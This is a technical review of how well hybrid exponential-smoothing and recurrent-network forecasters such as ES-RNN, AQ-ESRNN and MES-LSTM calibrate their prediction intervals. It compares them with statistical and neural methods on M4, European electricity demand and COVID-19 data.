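| Method | MSIS, yearly | MSIS, quarterly | MSIS, monthly | MSIS, all three | ACD, yearly | ACD, quarterly | ACD, monthly | ACD, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | 23.898 | 8.551 | 7.205 | 11.587 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| FFORMA | 27.477 | 9.384 | 8.656 | 13.397 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Card | 30.200 | 9.848 | 9.494 | 14.596 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
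| ETS | 34.900 | 9.452 | 8.297 | 15.030 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| GROEC | 35.844 | 9.420 | 8.029 | 15.115 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

ES-RNN had the lowest score and the smallest ACD at every frequency. Its total score was 14% lower than the runner-up's and 23% lower than that of ETS, a standard benchmark available in free software. ETS ranked ahead of all but three of the 18 entries.

Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so an ACD of more than 5 points must mean that coverage fell below the 95% target. ETS therefore covered 83.9% of the yearly values, and GROEC covered 78.6%.

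### Why the lead is largest on yearly series

ES-RNN's score is 32% below that of ETS on yearly series, 10% below on quarterly and 13% below on monthly. About a quarter of the series in the table are yearly, but they account for 77% of the difference in the total score.

If errors are normal, a 95% interval so narrow that it covers only 83.9% of outcomes has an expected score about 22% higher than one of the correct width. Widening the ETS intervals would then have reduced their yearly score from 34.9 to about 28.5, close to the runner-up's 27.5. By this estimate, more than half of ES-RNN's yearly lead over ETS is due to ETS intervals that were too narrow. The rest must come from ES-RNN intervals that were better centred or better matched to the volatility of each series.

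On quarterly and monthly series, the coverage of ETS intervals was within two percentage points of 95%. If errors are normal, the width error behind such a miss raises the score by only about 1%, so better overall calibration explains little of the 10% and 13% leads on those series.

A study of the M4 data by Castle and colleagues helps to explain the poor coverage on yearly series. They fitted their model to the yearly series and collected about 630,000 residuals. A normal distribution matched the middle of the residuals well, but there were more extreme residuals than it would produce. They then designed artificial yearly series that behave much like the real ones. In these series, growth varies around an average rate, and about 1% of years also have a shock more than five times the standard deviation of ordinary growth.

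Local methods have difficulty allowing for such rare shocks. With 28 yearly values, a typical length according to Castle and colleagues, about three in four artificial series contain no shock, so their history contains no evidence of the risk. Six years ahead, an interval based on ordinary variation extends 1.96 × √6 = 4.8 standard deviations either way. The chance of a shock within those six years is about 6%, and a shock usually puts the outcome outside the interval. Coverage at that horizon would be about 91.5% instead of 95%, even if the forecaster knew every other parameter exactly.

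A network trained on 23,000 yearly series has thousands of such shocks in its training data and can learn to make its intervals wide enough to allow for them. This is probably one reason for ES-RNN's good coverage on yearly data, although nobody has tested this directly. Shocks alone cannot explain why ETS intervals are too narrow, because their average yearly coverage was well below 91.5%. ETS intervals also don't fully account for uncertainty about the parameters and the trend, as discussed in the previous section.

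### Good coverage without a neural network

Montero-Manso and colleagues, the runners-up, achieved almost correct coverage without a neural network. For their point forecasts, they trained a machine learning model on the features of many series, such as the strength of the trend, and used it to choose the weights in a combination of standard methods. According to Wang and colleagues, their intervals were instead an equally weighted average of the 95% bounds of three simple methods: the naive method, which repeats the last value; the seasonal naive method, which repeats the last value from the same season; and Theta.

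Montero-Manso and colleagues may have done more than average the bounds of the three methods' intervals. Wang and colleagues also scored the methods separately. On yearly series, the naive and seasonal naive methods are identical and scored 56.6, while Theta scored 44.5. Averaging the bounds cannot give a worse score than the mean of these figures, 52.5, but a score of 27.5 would be a surprisingly large improvement when two of the three methods are the same. If all the intervals are too narrow, averaging also does not make them wide enough. Montero-Manso and colleagues probably rescaled the intervals or centred them on their own point forecasts as well, and neither step would require a neural network.

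Card's results are better than they look in the table, because Castle and colleagues submitted 90% intervals to a competition that scored them as 95% intervals. Card's coverage was 91.3% on yearly series, 92.1% on quarterly and 89.6% on monthly, all within about two points of the 90% target. With normal errors, submitting perfect 90% intervals instead of perfect 95% ones would worsen the score by about 6%.

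After the competition, Castle and colleagues revised the method and gave it 95% intervals of the form

exp(z ± c(s + π/T))

Here z is the forecast on a logarithmic scale, s is its standard error, including parameter uncertainty, and c comes from a Student t-distribution. The term π/T, where π depends on the frequency and horizon and T is the length of the series, widens the interval more for shorter series. If π were 0.6, for example, the term would add 0.03 to the standard error of a series with 20 values and 0.01 for one with 60. They set π by forecasting values withheld from the end of the training data, aiming for good coverage at all horizons and a low MSIS.

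The best revised version, Cardt, also averages in a third forecast, similar to Theta. The table compares it with ES-RNN.

| Series | ES-RNN, MSIS | Cardt, MSIS | ES-RNN, ACD | Cardt, ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23.90 | 25.77 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Quarterly | 8.55 | 8.71 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Monthly | 7.21 | 8.09 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two methods are about equally well calibrated on average. Cardt's MSIS, weighted by the number of series, is 12.5, so ES-RNN leads this carefully built statistical method by 7.5%, compared with 23% for ETS. The comparison favours Cardt somewhat, because Castle and colleagues designed it when the test data were already public, an advantage Smyl did not have.

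Another revised version keeps the original Card forecasts almost unchanged but uses the new interval formula. Its MSIS over all six frequencies was 13.31, 12% lower than the submitted entry's 15.18, while the competition's combined measure of point accuracy went from 0.865 to 0.864. About half of the improvement in MSIS may come from issuing 95% intervals instead of 90% ones.

ES-RNN therefore stood out in M4 for achieving a lower interval score than the runner-up at nearly the same coverage. Its intervals were probably narrower. With normal errors and correct bounds, width makes up 84% of the interval score, so smaller misses alone could hardly produce a 14% lead. The runner-up's slightly high coverage does not explain the lead either, since covering 96% instead of 95% raises the expected score by less than half a per cent. However, the published scores do not include average widths, and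 the size of the misses would matter more if the errors were heavy-tailed.

### Training on the competition's score

Smyl trained the interval networks using the competition's interval score, without its scaling, as the loss. This is a legitimate way to learn the quantiles, but it gave ES-RNN an advantage over ETS, which is not fitted to that score. The M4 results do not show how much of the benefit came from this loss and how much from combining smoothing equations with a recurrent network.

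Comparing the hybrid with a plain LSTM trained on the interval score would show what the smoothing equations contribute. Comparing it with ETS intervals rescaled to minimise that score on held-back data would show how much of the hybrid's lead a simple correction could remove. Results from the revised Card suggest that it could remove a good part.

M4 also provides little evidence about purely neural forecasters. The organisers counted only six pure machine learning methods among the entries, and none beat the benchmark combination of exponential smoothing methods on point forecasts. Stronger neural forecasters, such as N-BEATS, appeared later. The hybrid's win therefore does not show that hybrids produce better intervals than a good neural network.

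### Combining intervals from several methods

Wang and colleagues investigated whether choosing statistical methods to suit each series would give better intervals than using the same methods for every series. They generated 80,000 artificial series with a wide range of patterns, forecast them with eight standard methods, and recorded 42 features of each series. They then fitted a model for each method to predict the logarithm of its MSIS from these features. Given a new series, the program converts the predicted scores into weights, drops any method with less than a fifth of the largest weight, and averages the bounds of the rest.

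On the M4 series, this weighted combination had a total MSIS of 14.26, better than ETS but worse than the runner-up. Wang and colleagues warn that, unlike the entrants, they had access to the test data. A simple average of all the methods scored 16.16, worse than ETS alone, so the choice of methods to combine mattered.

The combination had worse coverage than ETS despite its lower score. Its ACD was 12.8 points on yearly series and 4.8 points across all series, compared with 11.1 and 4.0 for ETS. Choosing well among the methods improved the position and relative width of the intervals, but it did not compensate for component methods whose intervals were too narrow.

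Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Victor Richmond Jose re-examined the submitted intervals and concluded that the entries as a whole had failed to estimate uncertainty properly. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) report in *The M4 competition*, their editorial for the journal issue on the results, that Grushka-Cockayne and Jose also found that combining intervals improved on individual submissions. This fits the earlier analysis of averaged bounds. However, a combination would not necessarily beat ES-RNN, since most of the individual submissions were much weaker.

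Petropoulos and Svetunkov's entry, described in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, took the median of the interval bounds from four statistical models. It ranked sixth for prediction intervals.

### Other levels, horizons and groups of series

The competition asked only for 95% intervals, and a ranking at that level need not hold at others. Wang and colleagues scored the standard methods at both 80% and 95%. On yearly series, a random walk with drift, which extends the average past change, was slightly better than ETS at 80% (18.4 against 18.6) but much worse at 95% (42.8 against 34.9). The M4 results therefore do not show how ES-RNN would do at 80% or 99%.

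Averaging coverage over the horizon can also hide errors that cancel out. If coverage of a monthly series fell steadily from 99% one month ahead to 91% eighteen months ahead, the average would be 95%. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Castle and colleagues give ES-RNN's coverage at each step. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage charts for their own method also average over all horizons and do not show coverage at any particular one.

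ES-RNN's coverage was within half a percentage point of 95% on yearly, quarterly and monthly series. This is a limited test of calibration because each frequency had its own model, whose output constants could adjust average coverage for that frequency. A harder test would compare coverage across groups that share a model, such as calm and volatile monthly series.

ES-RNN's point forecasts were weaker on daily and weekly series, but this does not show that its intervals there were also poor. Castle and colleagues observe that much of the daily data is financial and that a random walk is very hard to beat on it. When the last value is already about the best point forecast, the quality of an interval depends mainly on how well the method estimates volatility, rather than on how well it predicts direction.

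Wang and colleagues also ranked their methods on every series and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. Among the individual methods, ETS had the lowest average MSIS on yearly series, but the random walk with drift, Theta and ARIMA all had better average ranks. ETS therefore did well on average because it avoided extremely bad scores, while other methods did better on a typical series.

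ES-RNN was not part of this test, so it is unclear whether its lead in MSIS reflects a modest advantage on most series or a large one on a few. Smyl's entry had the best average accuracy for point forecasts, but several others were statistically indistinguishable from it in the organisers' rank test. The same could be true of the intervals. Comparing ES-RNN and Cardt series by series would answer this question better than comparing averages again.

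### How far M4 resembles practical forecasting

How the organisers assembled the data may have favoured global methods. Castle and colleagues point out that the series cover different and unknown periods, so some may run later than others. If one series ends in 2007 and another in 2015, a network trained on both can learn from the second how economic series behaved in the 2008 financial crisis, and give the first a wider interval for the following years. No forecaster could have done this in 2007. ES-RNN could pick up such information through its shared weights, but ETS could not. Castle and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect.

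M4's mix of series is also unusual for many businesses. Fry and Brundage (2019), in *The M4 forecasting competition*, write that at Google they more often forecast daily, hourly or five-minute data, whereas 95% of M4 is yearly, quarterly or monthly. Forecasters in practice usually also have other information, such as weather, prices or a series' product category.

Fry and Brundage compared the M4 data with 145,000 daily series of Wikipedia page visits from a 2017 competition, which a recurrent neural network won. The Wikipedia series were much more random and less seasonal. They suggest that these differences may have been a key reason why statistical methods did better in M4 and machine learning did better on the Wikipedia series. If so, the size of ES-RNN's lead over ETS in M4 is a poor guide to how the two would compare on web traffic.

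Fry and Brundage were impressed by the best intervals in M4, and consider intervals essential for their work. Google builds data centre capacity to cover the 95th percentile of forecast demand or higher, and for some decisions the upper quantiles matter more than the point forecast. Since ES-RNN's intervals in M4 were somewhat too high, a planner who relied on the upper bounds would have tended to build too much capacity.

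Nikolopoulos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *On the M4.0 forecasting competition*, object that M4 has no series with intermittent demand, such as spare parts that sell only in some months. This gap matters particularly for ES-RNN, because the original model takes logarithms and cannot process series containing zeros without changes.

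## Interval results for electricity demand and COVID-19 data

M4 tested each method on one set of forecasts per series. Electricity demand allows a much longer test, because a year of hourly forecasts gives 8,760 intervals for each country. Smyl and several co-authors have tested four hybrids this way, using demand data from 35 European countries. Mathonsi and van Zyl tested another hybrid, MES-LSTM, on COVID-19 totals in 16 African countries.

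### Next-day electricity demand

Average demand in the European series ranges from 383 megawatt-hours per hour in Montenegro to 58,941 in Germany. Smyl and colleagues developed ES-dRNN on data from 2016 and 2017 and forecast the 24 hours of each day in 2018, with nominal 90% intervals. The version with attention used the same years. Smyl and colleagues trained the version with a context track on data from 2006 to 2015, chose its settings on 2016–17, and retrained it on all the data before 2018. The table gives the percentage of actual values inside, below and above the intervals.

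| Model | Inside | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| ES-dRNN | 90.14 ± 2.43 | 4.88 ± 1.29 | 4.98 ± 1.41 |
| With attention | 90.18 ± 2.86 | 4.74 ± 1.47 | 5.08 ± 1.61 |
| With attention and context | 90.51 ± 3.21 | 5.86 ± 1.85 | 3.63 ± 1.47 |

These percentages measure calibration directly, and average coverage is very close to 90% for all three models. This is partly because of hand tuning of the quantile levels, which were 4.5% and 97.5% for the context model instead of 5% and 95%. The tuning worked well enough in 2018, but a forecaster could similarly widen ETS intervals until they covered 90% of the 2017 values.

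The context model's intervals were slightly too high. In an average country, an operator who kept enough reserve to meet demand up to the upper bound would have run short in about 320 hours a year, instead of the expected 440. The point forecasts were also too high, by 0.25% on average. Smyl and colleagues left this bias in place because removing it might have increased the overall error.

The figures after the ± sign are presumably standard deviations across countries. Chance would produce a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points if hits and misses were independent from hour to hour, and 1.6 points if all 24 hours of a day always fell inside or outside the interval together. The reported 2.4 to 3.2 points therefore probably include real differences between countries. With the context model, roughly a third of the countries would have had coverage below 87.3% or above 93.7%. The spread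 grew with each version, although the average percentage error of the point forecasts fell from 2.23% to 1.93%.

Average coverage over a year can also hide periods of poor coverage. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) therefore measures coverage in a moving window of 100 forecasts and averages the squared distance from the nominal level. The hourly records would be long enough for this check, but the three studies report coverage only for the whole test period.

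For the context model, Smyl and colleagues also report an interval score, divided by each country's average demand, of "0.1229%". The percent sign must be a mistake. With point errors of 1.9%, even perfect intervals would score about 10% of demand if the errors were normal, so the figure is probably 0.1229, or 12.3%. The standard deviation of the scores is almost twice their average, which suggests that a few very high scores account for much of the average.

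None of the three studies reports coverage or interval scores for a competing model. Each compared its model's point forecasts with those of more than a dozen alternatives and tested the differences for significance. The context model's errors were significantly lower in 95% of the pairwise comparisons. One of its competitors was DeepAR, a recurrent network designed to forecast whole distributions, but the study compared only its point forecasts. The three studies therefore show that a hybrid's intervals can be calibrated on average, but not that they are better calibrated than those of other methods.

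### AQ-ESRNN and ten competitors

Smyl and colleagues tested AQ-ESRNN, the hybrid that can forecast any quantile, comparing both distributions and point forecasts. The horizon was 48 hours and the test year was again 2018. The most interesting competitor is AQ-N-BEATS, a purely neural model trained in the same way.

The statistical competitors were a seasonal naive forecast, ARIMA, ETS and Theta. Smyl and colleagues split each country's demand into 24 daily series, one for each hour of the day, and fitted these methods separately to each series, so unusual demand at noon could not affect the 6 p.m. forecast. The remaining neural competitors came from GluonTS: a small feed-forward network (MLP), DeepAR, WaveNet (originally a model for generating audio), and two attention-based models, Transformer and the temporal fusion transformer (TFT).

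| Model | CRPS | CRPS, % of demand | Point error, % | Calibration error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 502.6 | 3.95 | 5.08 | over 2.1 |
| ARIMA | 353.5 | 2.83 | 3.74 | over 2.1 |
| ETS | 325.8 | 2.64 | 3.48 | over 2.1 |
| Theta | 330.0 | 2.69 | 3.56 | 1.87 |
| MLP | 415.7 | 3.28 | 4.49 | 1.68 |
| DeepAR | 378.5 | 2.97 | 3.95 | over 4 |
| WaveNet | 293.4 | 2.52 | 3.39 | over 4 |
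| Transformer | 380.4 | 2.83 | 3.72 | over 4 |
| TFT | 325.8 | 2.92 | 3.96 | over 4 |
| AQ-N-BEATS | 211.2 | 1.84 | 2.47 | 2.11 |
| AQ-ESRNN | 195.9 | 1.72 | 2.32 | 1.57 |

(ETS and TFT have the same CRPS to two decimal places but different percentages, so one of the figures may be a copying error.)

AQ-ESRNN had the lowest CRPS, 40% below that of ETS. Large countries dominate this score, but AQ-ESRNN's is still 35% lower when each country's score is divided by its average demand. Smyl and colleagues also tested the differences between models separately for each country. AQ-ESRNN was significantly better than AQ-N-BEATS in 24 countries and worse in five. Both beat the other models in nearly all countries.

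CRPS is a combined score, but here it mostly reflects point forecast accuracy. For a calibrated normal forecast, CRPS is 71% of the average absolute error of the median. In the table, the second column is 73% to 78% of the third for all eleven models, even though some were badly calibrated. AQ-ESRNN's CRPS is 35% lower than that of ETS, and nearly all of this difference comes from its 33% lower point error.

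The last column gives the calibration error. For each of 101 quantile levels from 0.1% to 99.9%, Smyl and colleagues calculated the share of actual values at or below the forecast quantile, then averaged the distance between this share and the level. AQ-ESRNN had the smallest error, followed by the MLP and then Theta, a purely statistical method. The MLP ranked second despite its poor CRPS because the spread of its forecasts matched its large errors. Smyl and colleagues did not test the differences in calibration error for significance.

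Forecasts with the same calibration error of 1.57 points can have different interval coverage. If the forecasts are normal and their spread is 9% too small, the error is about 1.57 points, and a 90% interval covers only 86% of outcomes. If the spread is right but all quantiles are too high by 6% of a standard deviation, the error is the same, but the interval still covers almost exactly 90%.

Smyl and colleagues also plotted the coverage of prediction intervals at five levels from 50% to 99.8%. The intervals from DeepAR and Transformer were too narrow, mainly because their upper bounds were too low. The statistical methods' 50% intervals were too wide, while most models' intervals were too narrow at 98% and 99.8%. Fitting a normal distribution to heavy-tailed errors produces this pattern, although not all the models assumed a normal distribution. The two any-quantile models came close to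 the target coverage at the lower levels, but TFT did best at the highest levels, so a grid operator planning for rare peaks might not prefer the hybrid.

The calibration error is calculated from an average over all countries, so it can hide poor calibration in individual countries. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecaster from Google, on nine kinds of simulated series. Average coverage of the model's 80% intervals was between 80.2% and 83.4% at every series length, but coverage for individual combinations of series type and length ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%.

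The AQ-ESRNN study gives its validation period as January 2017 to December 2018, which includes the whole test year, and says that the final models were trained on the validation data too. The end date is probably a misprint for December 2017. If it is correct, the any-quantile models were trained on the same values they were tested on.

### How much the smoothing equations contribute

AQ-N-BEATS has neither smoothing equations nor a recurrent network, yet it achieved 84% of AQ-ESRNN's reduction in CRPS relative to WaveNet, the best of the earlier neural models. CRPS was 293.4 for WaveNet, 211.2 for AQ-N-BEATS, and 195.9 for AQ-ESRNN.

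Any-quantile training does not account for all of that first step. N-BEATS makes more accurate point forecasts than WaveNet even with ordinary training. In the next-day comparison that Smyl and colleagues made for the context model, its average percentage error was 2.56%, against 3.03% for WaveNet. The any-quantile models also used settings tuned on validation data, while Smyl and colleagues describe the GluonTS models as "out-of-the-box". To isolate the effect of the training method, they would also have had to train N-BEATS or the hybrid on a fixed set of quantiles.

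The smoothing equations can explain at most part of the remaining 7% difference between AQ-N-BEATS and AQ-ESRNN. When Smyl and colleagues replaced AQ-ESRNN's special recurrent cell with a standard LSTM, its CRPS rose to 204.0, which cut its lead to about 3%. AQ-ESRNN also receives the date, whereas the only inputs listed for AQ-N-BEATS are the past week's demand and the quantile level. Sorting the quantiles matters even more, since without it AQ-ESRNN would have done much worse than AQ-N-BEATS.

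The study does not include a version of AQ-ESRNN without smoothing equations, but Smyl and colleagues tested ES-dRNN without them. Removing the equations raised the average percentage error from 2.227% to 2.267%, while removing the date and the level of demand from the inputs instead raised it to 2.286%. Both effects are small, and the date and level appear to matter slightly more than the smoothing equations. The network can apparently learn most of the seasonality by itself in hourly data with a regular weekly pattern. It had much less opportunity to do so with the short series in M4.

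These experiments measured point accuracy, so they do not show whether the smoothing equations improve calibration. AQ-ESRNN's calibration error was about half a point smaller than that of AQ-N-BEATS, but any of the differences between the two models could have caused this. The comparison was probably fair to both models, since Boris Oreshkin, the lead author of the original N-BEATS paper, co-wrote the study.

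### COVID-19 totals in southern Africa

Mathonsi and van Zyl tested MES-LSTM on COVID-19 data from the 16 member states of the Southern African Development Community. They forecast the cumulative numbers of confirmed cases and deaths, using the last 10% of each country's daily record as test data. They trained each model 35 times and averaged the results. The statistical comparison models were linear regression, SARIMAX and VARMAX. The last two extend ARIMA with outside variables, and VARMAX also handles several series jointly. The other comparison models were a plain LSTM, DeepAR and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

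The table gives each model's 95% interval coverage, averaged over the 16 countries from the published figures for each, and the number of countries in which the model had the lowest interval score.

| Model | Coverage, cases | Coverage, deaths | Lowest score, cases | Lowest score, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MES-LSTM | 91.2% | 90.2% | 12 | 14 |
| LightGBM | 79.5% | 81.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Linear regression | 43.6% | 31.0% | 0 | 0 |
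| Plain LSTM | 38.1% | 36.8% | 0 | 0 |
| SARIMAX | 30.9% | 48.0% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepAR | 24.5% | 18.9% | 4 | 2 |
| VARMAX | 20.3% | 30.8% | 0 | 0 |

MES-LSTM performed clearly better on both measures, but its intervals were still too narrow. Its coverage was below 95% in 11 countries for cases and 13 for deaths, with a low of 74% for deaths in Mauritius.

The competitors' intervals have very low coverage mainly because their point forecasts are poor. A cumulative total keeps rising, so the test values are usually higher than any in the training data, and a network that receives unscaled totals has trouble forecasting values that high. In Angola, the plain LSTM's percentage error for cases was 69%, and none of the actual values fell inside its intervals. MES-LSTM first divides by the level or subtracts it, which largely avoids the problem. Forecasting daily increases instead of totals would also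 have avoided it, without any smoothing equations.

The plain LSTM had a percentage error below 10% in five countries: Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Its intervals there were better calibrated than those of the hybrid, MES-LSTM. On average, the plain LSTM covered 93% of the case totals and MES-LSTM covered 89%. For deaths, the figures were 92% and 88%. MES-LSTM nevertheless had better (lower) interval scores in all five countries.

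Mathonsi and van Zyl conclude from the low interval scores that MES-LSTM has the narrowest intervals. This does not follow from the score alone, and they do not report widths separately.

They examined South Africa more closely because MES-LSTM's point forecasts were worst there. They suggest that other countries were easier to forecast because those countries updated their figures less often. If so, some of the high coverage elsewhere reflects totals that did not change for days at a time. In South Africa, MES-LSTM's intervals covered 80.7% of case totals and 79.8% of death totals, while the plain LSTM's intervals covered more than 97% of both.

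In significance tests for South Africa, MES-LSTM's interval scores were better than those of every competitor at the 5% level. Its coverage was significantly better only than that of DeepAR and VARMAX, and only for deaths. The tests compare 35 training runs of the models on the same data, so they show that the results do not depend on lucky starting weights, but not that the ranking would hold in another period.

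The test period was also short, since the published coverage figures are consistent with 43 to 52 days. In Comoros, for example, coverage of 40.9% and 59.1% corresponds to 18 and 26 days out of 44. Successive totals are nearly the same, so a forecast that starts too low tends to miss for weeks. Each country therefore provides much less evidence than the same number of independent days would. The epidemic probably also developed similarly in neighbouring countries, so their results are not fully independent of each other.

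The choice of competitors also favours the hybrid. The study leaves out a simple benchmark that adds the past week's average daily increase to the latest total. It also leaves out ETS, although MES-LSTM is built on exponential smoothing. Mathonsi and van Zyl do not make clear whether all the models received new data during the test period. A model given the actual totals for the latest 14 days has a large advantage over one that forecasts seven weeks from a single date.

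MES-LSTM's intervals leave out observation noise but still achieved about 90% coverage, so the omission reduced coverage less than it could have. This result may not hold for daily new cases, which vary much more than cumulative totals. In South Africa, coverage was only marginally higher at higher nominal levels. If errors were normal, a 98% interval would be 41% wider than a 90% interval and cover 8 percentage points more. The small increase suggests that when the forecasts missed, the actual values were far outside the interval.

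Several published figures also cast doubt on the comparison:

- The percentage error that Mathonsi and van Zyl use cannot exceed 200%, but they list 636.9% for SARIMAX in Tanzania.
- LightGBM's typical error for cases is around 30,000 in every country, even in Comoros, where all other models have errors below 1,500.
- DeepAR's intervals for South African cases covered almost everything at the 90% and 95% levels but nothing at 98%. A 98% interval from the same distribution contains the 95% interval, so its coverage cannot be lower.
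- DeepAR's intervals for Angolan cases contained no actual values, yet its interval score was only 54,876. With a penalty factor of 40, the values must have been less than 1,400 cases outside the interval on average, although DeepAR's typical error was almost 24,000.

Mistakes in running or scoring the competitors could explain these figures. MES-LSTM's own coverage may still be correct, but its lead over the other models is weak evidence that hybrids produce better intervals.

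### Evidence from other researchers

Smyl, Dudek and Pełka co-wrote all four electricity studies, which used the same 35 countries and test year. The studies are therefore closer to one experiment with successive models than to four separate tests. The same three researchers also proposed the monthly electricity hybrid in Dudek et al. (2020). Mathonsi and van Zyl worked independently, but their model differs considerably from ES-RNN in how it is trained and how it forms intervals.

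*Fourier-Enhanced Recurrent Neural Networks for Electrical Load Time Series Downscaling* (2025) shows how much coverage can vary between electricity series. The recurrent network it presents estimates hourly demand from coarser data and has no exponential smoothing equations. Its 95% intervals are calculated by assuming normal errors with a spread estimated from residuals. The test covered four areas of the United States, with 70 windows in each.

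| Area | Average misses | Worst hour | Best hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP | 14.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| COMED | 2.1% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| DAYTON | 5.1% | 12.9% | 1.4% |
| DEOK | 9.6% | 18.6% | 2.9% |

Average coverage over the four areas is 92%, close to the 95% target, but intervals for AEP missed almost three times as often as the intended 5%. With only 70 windows, the 12.9% miss rate for DAYTON's worst hour could be due to chance, but the 24.3% for AEP's worst hour could not. The study attributes the differences mainly to how volatile demand is in each area. A hybrid that learns its bounds from recent data might adapt better to these differences, but testing this would require running both kinds of model on the same series and reporting coverage for each area and hour.

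## Comparison with purely neural and pretrained forecasters

N-BEATS, a neural network without smoothing equations, made more accurate point forecasts than ES-RNN on the M4 series. A year earlier, ES-RNN had beaten every purely neural entry in the competition, which suggested that networks needed to be combined with smoothing equations. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues report the results in *N-BEATS* (2019) using M4's combined measure of point accuracy, which averages a percentage error and a scaled error, each relative to a benchmark that repeats the last seasonally adjusted value. The benchmark scores 1, and lower scores are better.

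| M4 series | ES-RNN | N-BEATS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.778 | 0.758 | 2.6% |
| Quarterly | 0.847 | 0.800 | 5.5% |
| Monthly | 0.836 | 0.819 | 2.0% |
| Weekly, daily and hourly | 0.920 | 0.840 | 8.7% |
| All | 0.821 | 0.795 | 3.2% |

The gap between N-BEATS and ES-RNN is widest on the weekly, daily and hourly series. Smyl later found that ES-RNN's smoothing coefficients had not finished training on the daily and weekly data, so an easily fixed setting may explain part of this gap. N-BEATS also had an advantage because the M4 test values were public by 2019, whereas Smyl had to forecast them without seeing them.

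N-BEATS is a stack of feed-forward blocks. Each block receives a window of recent values and returns a forecast and a "backcast", its reconstruction of the window. The model subtracts the backcast from the window and passes the remainder to the next block. The final forecast is the sum of all the blocks' forecasts. Suppose the window is 100, 104, 108, 112, and the first block returns the backcast 99, 103, 107, 110 and a forecast of 114. The next block receives 1, 1, 1, 2. If it forecasts 1.5, the total so far is 115.5.

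The network has no parameters specific to a series. Its shared weights have to recognise the level, trend and seasonal pattern from the window alone. Oreshkin and colleagues also built a version that restricts some blocks to smooth trends and others to repeating seasonal patterns. It scored 0.798 overall, and the unrestricted version scored 0.797, so imposing these shapes made practically no difference to accuracy. (The figures in the table come from an ensemble of both versions.)

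A network therefore did not need smoothing equations for point forecasts on M4. The original N-BEATS cannot be compared with ES-RNN on coverage or interval score, because it returns only one number for each future date. AQ-N-BEATS, its any-quantile version, produces intervals, but it had a higher CRPS and a larger calibration error than the hybrid on European electricity demand.

### Echo state and plain recurrent networks

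*Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* ranks ES-RNN first, which seems at first to favour the hybrid. An echo state network is a recurrent network whose recurrent weights keep their random starting values. Training fits only the final linear layer, which takes well under a second per series. The table gives the scaled errors of the point forecasts on the benchmark's 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly M4 series. Each scaled error is the average absolute error divided by the same measure of past changes used in MSIS.

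| Method | Monthly, mean | Monthly, median | Quarterly, mean | Quarterly, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | 0.870 | 0.679 | 1.097 | 0.813 |
| ARIMA | 0.897 | 0.733 | 1.139 | 0.872 |
| Echo state network | 0.898 | 0.723 | 1.111 | 0.875 |
| ETS | 0.905 | 0.713 | 1.121 | 0.868 |
| Plain recurrent network | 1.514 | 1.145 | 1.995 | 1.485 |

The benchmark uses the ES-RNN forecasts published after M4 without retraining the model, so it is a new analysis of part of the competition and not an independent confirmation of its result. The subset is also selective, because it excludes series with more than 20 years of history.

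The plain recurrent network's forecasts also come from M4, where the organisers fitted a separate network to each short series. Its monthly error is 74% higher than that of ES-RNN, which learned from many series. The organisers had already detrended and seasonally adjusted the plain network's data, so most of the difference could come from the lack of shared training. The results of N-BEATS, which has shared weights and no smoothing, suggest that it does.

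In a paired test across the individual series, ES-RNN was significantly more accurate than the echo state network on monthly data but not on quarterly data.

The echo state network can smooth its hidden state with a coefficient α, as Dixon's α-RNN does. In a search over 1,320 combinations of settings, the best one for each frequency had α = 1, which means no smoothing. Smoothing the hidden state evidently did not help here, but we can't tell from this whether smoothing the observations would have.

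### How DeepAR produces a distribution

DeepAR is a recurrent network that shares its weights across many series, like ES-RNN, but it has no smoothing equations. It divides each series by its average value and learns seasonality from past values and the calendar. Lim and Zohren describe the usual way for such networks to express uncertainty. At each step, the network outputs the mean μ and standard deviation ζ of a normal distribution for the next value. Training maximises the probability of the actual values y, which amounts to minimising

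log ζ + (y − μ)²/(2ζ²)

The first term favours a narrow distribution, and the second penalizes errors that are large compared with ζ. If the typical error is 10, the loss is 3.61 for ζ = 5, 2.80 for ζ = 10 and 3.12 for ζ = 20, so training pushes ζ towards the typical error size.

For later steps, the program draws a random value from this distribution, feeds it back into the network as if it were an observation, and continues to the end of the horizon. It repeats this many times and takes the interval from the percentiles of the simulated paths. As with deep state space models, a user can sum the values along each path to get an interval for their total.

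The drawback is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a series keeps 95% of its distance from its long-run average at each step, plus noise, but the network has learned 90% instead. The network's 95% interval covers almost 95% of outcomes one step ahead. At 24 steps, the simulated paths return to the average too quickly, and the interval covers only about 85%. ES-RNN avoids this problem by producing the bounds for all steps at once.

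In the European electricity comparison, DeepAR had a higher CRPS than both ETS and AQ-ESRNN, and its intervals were too narrow. However, it ran with default settings, and careful tuning might have helped. The COVID-19 study's figures for DeepAR are too doubtful to add much.

In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) use a network that outputs a whole quantile function without assuming a normal distribution. The function is a chain of straight segments that can only rise, so its quantiles cannot cross. AQ-ESRNN had to sort its quantiles afterwards to prevent crossing. Van Belle and colleagues also penalize large changes between successive forecasts for the same date, because revising orders costs a company money.

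### Pretrained forecasters

Since about 2023, several groups have trained large networks on huge collections of time series from many fields. A user supplies the recent history of a new series and gets a forecast without fitting anything. The best-known models are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. Most use attention, but TiRex is recurrent and builds on a recent extension of the LSTM. These models typically rescale each series by the mean and standard deviation of its recent window, rather than dividing by a smoothed level, and rely on pretraining to recognise seasonal patterns.

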